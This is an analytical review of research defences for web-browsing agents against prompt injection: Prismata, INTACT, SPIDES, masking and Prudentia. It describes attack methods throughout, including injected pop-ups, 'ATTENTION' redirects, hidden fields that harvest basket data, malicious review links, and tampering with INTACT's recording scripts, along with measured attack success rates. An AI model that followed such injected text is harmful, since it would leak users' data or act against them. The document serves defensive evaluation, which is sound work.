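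The pop-ups test only part of what Prismata is for. Each one is an overlay from an outside party that Alice's agent almost never needs, so Prismata can stop the attack by recognising the overlay as outside content and removing it. Stopping an injection that directs the agent to the shop's own password form is harder, because no defence can remove that form from every page. The survey's last step also treated links to other sites as out of scope, although the pop-ups are designed to make the agent follow such a link.

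In a further test on 20 WebArena tasks, adaptive versions of the three pop-ups succeeded against the undefended agent in 100%, 65% and 85% of attempts, and never against Prismata. If each pop-up was tried once per task, zero successes in 20 attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%. The result is encouraging, but an attacker with access to the system could make many more attempts.

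### One success in 21

The trial on WASP comes closer to the harder problem. WASP's attacks use functions of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, such as deleting a project or changing the user's email address. Villa and Tan tested all 21 attacker goals with each of two user tasks.

Without Prismata, one attack succeeded with the first user task, changing the user's email address, and none succeeded with the second. With Prismata, no attacks succeeded. This is the behaviour Villa and Tan intended, because the email form belongs to the site and is harmless in itself, but has nothing to do with the task. However, this is a single case, and the undefended agent resisted the other 41 combinations.

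Older agents were resistant for a different reason. Most of the attacks that diverted them failed because the agents were not capable enough to complete the injected task. Evtimov and colleagues found that agents in 2025 began to follow the injected instructions in 16% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. OpenAI's o1, for instance, began in 85.7% of cases and finished in 16.7%. Villa and Tan's agent started on an injected task only once, so the benchmark's original attacks seem too crude to divert a newer model.

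The standard injection starts with "ATTENTION" and tells the agent to visit a certain address before doing anything else. The GitLab issue that carried these attacks had a conspicuous title, "A note from a gentleman thief", which Nikolić and colleagues replaced when they strengthened the attacks. A harder test of Prismata would use scripts like those Meng and colleagues wrote, which could try every forbidden action and record which ones Prismata's labels allowed.

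### Agreement with an expert

Villa and Tan also tested the labels directly. They replaced the labelling model in Biba parsing with a human expert, kept the rest of the system the same, and compared which elements remained available to the agent. The expert labelled 20 page views from five WebArena sites, taking about an hour on each. None of the pages contained an attack.

All six models the researchers tested had a precision above 93%. GPT-5.4-nano had the highest, at 98.69%, but its recall was only 82.69%. If these averages held on a page where it admitted 200 elements, the expert would reject about 2.6 of them, and the model would withhold about 41 others that the expert would have left available. A model with 93% precision would wrongly admit 14 out of 200.

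The averages do not show which elements the model got wrong, so the 2.6 errors could include the button that saves a new delivery address.

In Cases 1 and 2, Eve can't cause such a mistake, but she can find it by running Prismata on a copy of the shop with a similar request. She can then write an injection that uses one of the controls Prismata wrongly leaves available. A mistake that doesn't depend on her text is also likely to recur, because the path to the button will be the same the next time an agent opens the page.

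In reply to doubts about accuracy, Villa and Tan argue that the action gate may still block an element that Biba parsing has mislabelled, and that the attack trials show how the whole system performs when some labels are wrong. They chose pages without attacks because an attacker can write only in places that belong to users or outside parties, and Prismata restricts those places if it labels them correctly. They caution that the expert could have made mistakes from fatigue, and describe the labels as heuristic. They compare Prismata to a spam filter, which makes errors but is still useful as one layer of protection.

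The comparison with a spam filter is fair for the labels, but it leaves out the limits that Prismata's design puts on an attacker. A spammer can rewrite a message until the filter lets it through. Eve can use the same method against Prismata only where her words are on the path to a control and no recognised cue comes before them.

### Time and cost

Labelling every path requires many calls to language models. In runs of 20 WebArena tasks, the agent's own calls took 1,650 seconds without Prismata and 1,781 seconds with it. Prismata's calls added the following:

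| Part of Prismata | Time spent on model calls |
|---|---|
| Policy model | 459 seconds |
| Action gate | 1,098 seconds |
| Biba parsing | 790 seconds |

Added together, the calls took 2.5 times as long as they did without the defence. A user would wait less than this total, because Prismata makes many of its calls at the same time.

The cost of a run rose from $1.11 to $1.62, or from about 5.5 to 8 cents per task. The increase is modest because Prismata stores its decisions and reuses them when the same structure appears again. This reuse and the model provider's caching together saved $2.92, so the same runs would have cost around $4.55 without them.

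The survey supports reusing labels. As the researchers processed more pages from a site, a growing share of the paths were ones they had already seen. That share grew quickly in the Mind2Web tasks, where people return to similar pages, and more slowly in Common Crawl. Stored labels will therefore help least when an agent visits a small shop for the first time. Such shops are also the least likely to have handwritten labels, so they are where Alice would need Prismata most. Prismata will also apply a wrong stored label to every page with the same structure until the label is replaced.

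### Images, changing pages and mixed tasks

Villa and Tan tested Prismata with an agent that read the accessibility tree, and they say Prismata does not protect against attacks through images or sound. Eve could post a photograph of a bow tie with instructions printed across it. An agent that works from screenshots could read the instructions unless the software also covered the photograph in the screenshot. The original pop-up study was about agents that look at the screen, so Prismata's good results against the adapted pop-ups may not hold for those agents.

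Prismata also labels a copy of the page, and the page may change before the agent clicks. Villa and Tan regard this as a limitation of all agents that work from a captured page, because the agent relies on the same copy.

Some tasks need access that Prismata would normally restrict. If Alice ran the shop and asked her agent to answer customers' reviews, the agent would have to read strangers' text and write replies. Removing the reviews or making them read-only would make the task impossible. Villa and Tan suggest that a separate, quarantined web agent could handle this part of the task, but leave its design to future research.

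Content from third-party scripts is a problem even for Alice's simple purchase. An advertising script might add a panel called "checkout-help" to the product section. Nothing above the panel would mark it as outside content, and its name suggests that it belongs to the shop. The labelling model in Biba parsing would have to infer who wrote the panel from that name and the elements above it, before seeing anything inside. Iqbal objects to relying on a model's judgement instead of a record of authorship. He adds that whatever such labels miss still reaches a single model that plans over the whole page.

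## Recording in the browser who wrote each element

When an advertising script adds a "checkout-help" panel to Alice's product page, the browser runs that script. Software could note at that moment which script created the panel, and no model would have to guess the author from the panel's name. INTACT, which Iqbal built at Washington University in St. Louis and presented in October 2026, keeps such a record for every element. It works in four stages:

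1. As the page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element.
2. It works out what each element can do from the web's standards for HTML and accessibility.
3. It shows a planning model one element at a time and asks whether the task needs that element.
4. Ordinary code carries out the resulting plan. It rejects any step that an element does not support, and asks the user before acting on third-party content.

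### How INTACT identifies the author

INTACT loads a script into every frame before the page's own scripts run. This script wraps the browser functions that create, insert and change elements. When another script calls one of these functions, the wrapper checks the call stack, the list of functions currently running, to find the responsible script's address. INTACT attributes the element to the site (the first party) if that script comes from the page's registered domain, and to a third party otherwise.

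A script can obscure its origin by running text as code, because such code has no address. INTACT gives that code an artificial address that leads back to the script that created it. If INTACT still cannot identify the script, it treats the element as untrusted. This happened for 1.6% of the elements that scripts created or changed in Iqbal's crawl. INTACT also correctly attributed all 24 of his purpose-built test cases.

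Comparing domains can mistake a site's own content for a third party's, and vice versa. INTACT counts samsclubimages.com as a third party, even though Sam's Club uses it to serve files. If Alice's shop kept a copy of an advertiser's script on its own domain, INTACT would count whatever that script wrote as the shop's.

### Third-party elements on 1,270 pages

In September 2026 Iqbal crawled the landing pages of 1,270 popular websites in fifteen categories. He compared INTACT's record with the browser's standard attribution, which assigns an element to a third party only if the element is in a third party's frame or loads a resource, such as an image, from a third party.

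The standard attribution assigned 10.0% of the elements on an average page to third parties, while INTACT assigned 22.7%, about 2.3 times as many. Across all pages, the standard attribution credited 58.7% of third-party elements to the site itself. Many of these elements could do more than display text:

| What the third-party element can do | Elements found | Share the standard attribution missed |
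|---|---|---|
| Accept typed text | 1,393 | 90.3% |
| Submit a form | 1,659 | 92.2% |
| Open another page | 176,996 | 75.6% |

This gap weakens defences that rely on origins. Chrome's agent is designed to exclude frames from unrelated sites, but an advertisement that a script writes directly into the shop's page has the shop's origin, so it passes that check.

The figures overstate how much of a page comes from outsiders, because they include files that a site serves from a second domain. They also include any of the site's own elements to which a third-party script has attached an event listener (code that runs when, for example, someone clicks). An analytics script that counts clicks on the order button could therefore make it a third-party element, and INTACT would ask Alice before pressing it. Third-party scripts had changed some of the site's own elements on 65.8% of the pages. The crawl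 covered only landing pages, so it does not show how often this happens to order buttons.

### What an element can do

INTACT has 76 rules that derive an element's capabilities from its tag and attributes, and 14 more that adjust those capabilities for the element's surroundings. A paragraph cannot be clicked unless it is inside a link or button, and a disabled button loses all its interactions. The rules also list possible effects, such as opening a page or sending a request.

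These effects are less specific than semantic actions. Iqbal leaves a separate layer to decide whether a request amounts to a purchase, so the "Place order" button and the "Save" button for Alice's password could have the same capabilities. INTACT therefore does not close the semantic gap, and it has no separate policy listing what Alice's task permits. If the planning model mistakenly chose the password button, the code would press it as long as the button belonged to the shop.

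### Planning one element at a time

For each element, the planning model receives the user's request and the element's own tag, text and visible attributes. It also receives a list of the operations chosen so far, without any text from the elements involved, and a note of whether the current element is inside a form. It outputs whether the task needs the element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option. It cannot name a different element.

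This is often enough context. Suppose Alice asks her agent to change her delivery address on an account page that has three "Save" buttons. When the model reaches the right button, the list shows that the model has just typed into a field in the same form.

A page can have thousands of elements, so INTACT first divides it into chunks of about 1,500 characters and asks the model which chunk the task needs. The model reads all the text in a chunk during these calls, so an attacker's text could draw the planner to the wrong part of the page. That might make the task fail but would not produce an action. The list of earlier operations is a second indirect route. If the model decides to click an attacker's button, that click appears in the list and may affect how the model interprets the next element.

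Iqbal illustrates the benefit with a checkout page that embeds a payment company's card form in a frame. The same-origin policy prevents the company from reading the basket. The company adds a field that the user can't see, with placeholder text requesting the names of the items in the basket. A planner that read the whole page typed the names into the field. INTACT's planner could not, because its input for that field did not include the names.

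### The attack test

In a larger test, Iqbal copied 1,091 of the crawled pages and inserted one attack into each copy. He instructed the model, gpt-6-luna, to behave like a compromised agent and follow injected instructions. Half the attacks were notes with an instruction to click something else on the page, and the other half were input fields with an instruction to copy in text from elsewhere on the page. For comparison, he also tested a conventional planner, which received the whole page in one call.

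| Attack | Pages | Whole-page planner followed it | Attack got through INTACT's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click another element | 545 | 404 (74.1%) | 8 (1.5%) |
| Copy text into the attacker's field | 546 | 393 (72.0%) | 132 (24.2%) |
| All | 1,091 | 797 (73.1%) | 140 (12.8%) |

The eight steps in the first row were clicks on the note itself, which INTACT's code would reject because the note had nothing to click. The 132 steps in the second row would have triggered requests for the user's consent. In 101 of them, the planner proposed only clicking the attacker's "Continue" button. It never copied the text the attacker wanted, while the whole-page planner copied it in 345 cases.

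Because the model was told to obey, these results depend less on the wording of the attacks than most tests of prompt injection do. But the two totals measure different outcomes. Iqbal examined both sets of plans without executing them, and the whole-page planner would have carried out its steps, while INTACT would have waited for an answer. The whole-page planner also had no defence, so the test does not show whether INTACT is better than masking or Prismata.

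### INTACT and Eve's review

Every attack in that test came from a third party, but Eve's review does not count as third-party content. INTACT assumes an honest site owner and trusts whatever the site's own server and scripts deliver. If the shop's server includes the review in the page's HTML, no script creates it, so INTACT assigns it to the shop. INTACT does the same if one of the shop's own scripts fetches the review from the shop's server. It would mark the review as untrusted only if an outside service inserted it with its own script or frame.

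Iqbal suggests an extension that would mark a script as tainted once it receives data from a third party. This would not help with Eve's review either, because the data comes from the shop. The paper's introduction cites real attacks in which Reddit comments led agents to leak login codes and card numbers. If Reddit delivers those comments itself, INTACT would record them as Reddit's own content.

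Eve's original attack should still fail, because INTACT plans one element at a time. The model reads her instruction only while it considers the paragraph containing it, and nobody can click or type in a paragraph. Every call includes Alice's request, so when the model reaches the reply box, it sees that Alice wants a bow tie, but not what Eve wrote. It doesn't see Alice's card details either, unless Alice included them in her request.

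Eve is more likely to succeed if she can put her words on a clickable element. If the shop allows links in reviews, she could post one labelled "Continue to checkout". If the shop copies her review's title into the label of the "Reply" button, the model will read the title when it decides whether to press that button. INTACT does not prompt for consent in either case, because it treats both elements as the shop's.

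The attack test suggests this weakness matters. When a third-party script placed a field and a "Continue" button in the site's own document, the planner proposed a step that used them in 119 of 273 cases (44%). Consent requests would have protected the user in those cases. Eve's success rate would probably be lower, because shops rarely let reviewers post buttons and a normal model has no instructions to obey.

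INTACT also limits what Alice can ask for. Its planner cannot compare values across elements, so it could order a tie she named but could not choose one based on several reviews of the clasp. Eve's fake praise would have no effect, but only because the agent could not make that choice.

### Lost tasks and added time

To measure how much is lost by planning with so little context, Iqbal had a language model judge both planners' choices on the same 1,091 pages without attacks. On 40 tasks (3.7%), only the whole-page planner had chosen suitable elements. The judge was often uncertain, usually because the outcome depended on a later page. Those 40 tasks were 6.5% of the 611 on which it reached a verdict about both plans.

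Both figures may be too low, because the judge was the same model as the planners and was not shown which operations they proposed. INTACT's plans also had about twice as many steps, and the judge did not penalize plans merely for including extra elements. Most of the extra steps changed nothing, but about 1,000 followed other routes through the site. An unnecessary click could matter more on a shopping site, where it might add a second tie to the basket.

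INTACT took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the whole-page planner, because it made about 55 model calls instead of one. The median cost rose from 0.21 to 0.45 cents. Most elements are irrelevant to the task, so INTACT could evaluate many of them at once and repeat only the decisions that a new step affects. Iqbal estimates that this would reduce the median time to 12.5 seconds, but he has not built this version.

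### Scripts that tamper with the record

INTACT's recording script runs in the same environment as the page's scripts, so a page script could alter or bypass the wrappers. Iqbal assumes that none does. INTACT treats an element without a record as part of the original HTML, so an advertiser that bypassed the wrappers could have its panel counted as the shop's.

Under Iqbal's threat model, this is less of a problem than it seems. A script in the shop's own document can already read the page and press the order button without deceiving an agent. A script in an embedded frame from another site does need the agent, but whatever it creates stays in that frame, which INTACT already treats as untrusted. Tampering would still help an attacker get something only the agent has, such as a card number in Alice's request.

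Moving the wrappers into the browser would put them out of reach of page scripts. Iqbal cites VisibleV8, a research tool that records script activity inside Chrome and that its developers maintained across ten versions of the browser. A browser could also cover shadow roots (separate element trees that some page components use) and content that browser extensions insert, both of which the current record misses.

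### Objections to masking and Prismata

Iqbal's main objection to masking is that a site's owner cannot mark everything third-party scripts will add. Nikolić and colleagues can reply that their marks cover strangers' content "regardless of its origin", including the reviews that INTACT attributes to the shop. This is a good reply for reviews, but it does not address scripts that write outside the marked parts of a page.

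Iqbal cites the GitLab test, in which one wrong label let 6% of attacks through, to show the harm a missing mark can do. The label was on an issue description, which GitLab's own server delivers, so INTACT's record would also have classified the description as trusted. Planning one element at a time would probably have stopped the injection, but it would also have made the task impossible, because the right comment depended on the description, which INTACT's planner could not have seen while considering the comment box.

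Iqbal also objects that masking and Prismata restrict untrusted content even though third parties provide useful links and forms. The objection applies more to Prismata, which can make such content read-only, than to masking, which lets the agent click a placeholder.

Iqbal objects that Prismata relies on a model to judge who wrote each element. Villa, Tan and colleagues can reply that their system tries to identify users' content even when the site's own server delivers it. Prismata's action gate also blocks controls that the task does not need, whoever wrote them. The gate could therefore block a "Message" button that an advertiser's script had disguised as the shop's, even if Prismata misidentified its author.

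INTACT also relies on a model's judgement. Its planner and Prismata's action gate both decide about one control at a time, and both read any text an attacker has put on it. Prismata's gate also reads the elements enclosing the control, which gives it more context but also adds places where an attacker's text could appear. Prismata then gives the filtered page to an agent that can compare reviews, which INTACT's planner cannot do.

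Iqbal suggests that other defences could use INTACT's record. For example, a masking system could hide everything that third-party scripts inserted and rely on the owner's marks for reviews. The shop would still have to supply those marks.

### SPIDES: marks for secrets as well as strangers' text

In *SPIDES*, also from October 2026, site owners write the labels. Each label records whether the owner can vouch for an element and which websites may receive its content. The user keeps a list of sites whose labels they trust, and everything on other sites counts as untrusted. On a listed site, anything without a label counts as trusted and public, so a shop that forgot to label its reviews would expose the agent to Eve's text.

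The agent sees placeholders for untrusted or private content. It can have a quarantined model process the hidden text, or it can reveal the text to itself. If it reveals untrusted text, its context becomes untrusted, and any later click or navigation on a listed site needs the user's approval.

SPIDES treats every click on a listed site as potentially harmful, so it doesn't have to determine what each button does. This avoids the semantic gap but can lead to many approval requests. If Alice's agent revealed the reviews to find a sturdy clasp, it would need approval to open a product page, fill the basket and place the order. SPIDES limits an attacker's influence but doesn't confine the agent to its task. If the agent had revealed nothing untrusted, it could click on anything, including controls the task didn't need.

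The researchers tested SPIDES on MicroNet, a set of 28 linked websites that they built and labelled themselves, with 56 user tasks and 56 attacks. Where an attack used injected instructions, they assumed the worst. As soon as the instructions reached the agent's model, the test replaced the model's output with the actions the attacker wanted. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5:

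| Defence | Successful attacks, lowest to highest by model |
|---|---|
| Approval for sending data between sites | 53.2% to 73.2% |
| Untrusted content masking | 4.6% to 6.8% |
| SPIDES | 0% |

All the attacks that got past masking supplied false data instead of instructions. Only six attacks were of this kind, and between 43% and 63% of attempts succeeded. SPIDES stopped them because the agent's next actions needed approval once the data was revealed.

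One attack was the direct message that asks the agent to copy a private recovery email address into a public profile. SPIDES would let the agent type the address into the profile, because the address and the profile belong to the same site, but it blocked the click on "Save changes" that would have published it. This protection depends on typing alone changing nothing, which the researchers assume. A site that saved each field automatically would publish the address before the agent clicked.

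The zero follows from the design if the labels are right and the user refuses every request caused by an attack. SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of ordinary tasks. On three models, it scored about 5 to 11 percentage points lower than an undefended agent. It did slightly better on one of the other two models and clearly better on the other, partly because hiding passwords and phishing messages avoided some refusals by the providers' safety filters. These completion rates include tasks in which a simulated user approved every request, with an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task.

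### How often the agent has to ask

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose a way to measure how much a secure agent can do without approval. Suppose the agent attempts n tasks, and let v(τᵢ) be the number of actions in run τᵢ that the policy cannot show to be safe. Each such action needs a person's approval. The task completion rate with at most k approvals is

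TCR@k = (number of runs that complete their task with v(τᵢ) ≤ k) / n.

TCR@0 is therefore the share of tasks the agent completes without asking anyone. A second measure, the approval load, adds up v(τᵢ) over successful runs only, because a real user would probably have stopped the failed ones.

In AgentDojo tests with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model, an agent that asked for approval before every consequential action had a TCR@0 of 24.3%. An existing system that tracks where data comes from and asks only when its rules require it reached 50.1%. Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, reached 59.1%. It enforces the same rules, but its model is also given those rules and can look for a plan that avoids approvals.

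Prudentia needed no approvals on WASP, and no attacks succeeded. An agent that asked before every consequential browser action averaged between 1 and 3.65 approvals per task. However, WASP's ordinary tasks are commenting and upvoting. Like buying a named bow tie, these do not depend on text written by strangers, whereas choosing a bow tie by its reviews does.

On these measures, INTACT seems to require little from users. Its plans for ordinary tasks would have triggered no consent requests on 979 of the 1,091 pages (90%). This is not a TCR@0 of 90%, because Iqbal did not check whether the plans would complete the tasks. The low number of requests also depends on trusting everything the site delivers, including reviews.

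In 58 of the other 112 tasks, INTACT would have shown Alice a request about a cookie or privacy dialog, and in another 22, a request about the site's own content on a second domain. In most of the tasks with requests, Alice would therefore have been deciding on routine matters, which could teach her to approve without looking. Kolluri and colleagues cite older research on this effect, known as confirmation fatigue, but their experiments and those in *SPIDES* assume a user who always answers correctly.

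One vendor's users approved 93% of their coding agent's requests. If INTACT's users approved attackers' requests at the same rate, about 11% of the attacks in Iqbal's test would go ahead. That is far below 73.1%, and most of those attacks would achieve only a click on the attacker's own button. But it falls well short of the guarantee that an attentive user would provide.

Prudentia can make fewer requests by asking the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows. For a message containing ten errands, this replaces ten approvals with one. Alice could also vouch for the bow tie's reviews, and her agent could then choose and order a tie without further questions. She would have to read the reviews first. If she missed Eve's instruction among them, the agent would treat it as trusted text and wouldn't ask her before acting on it.
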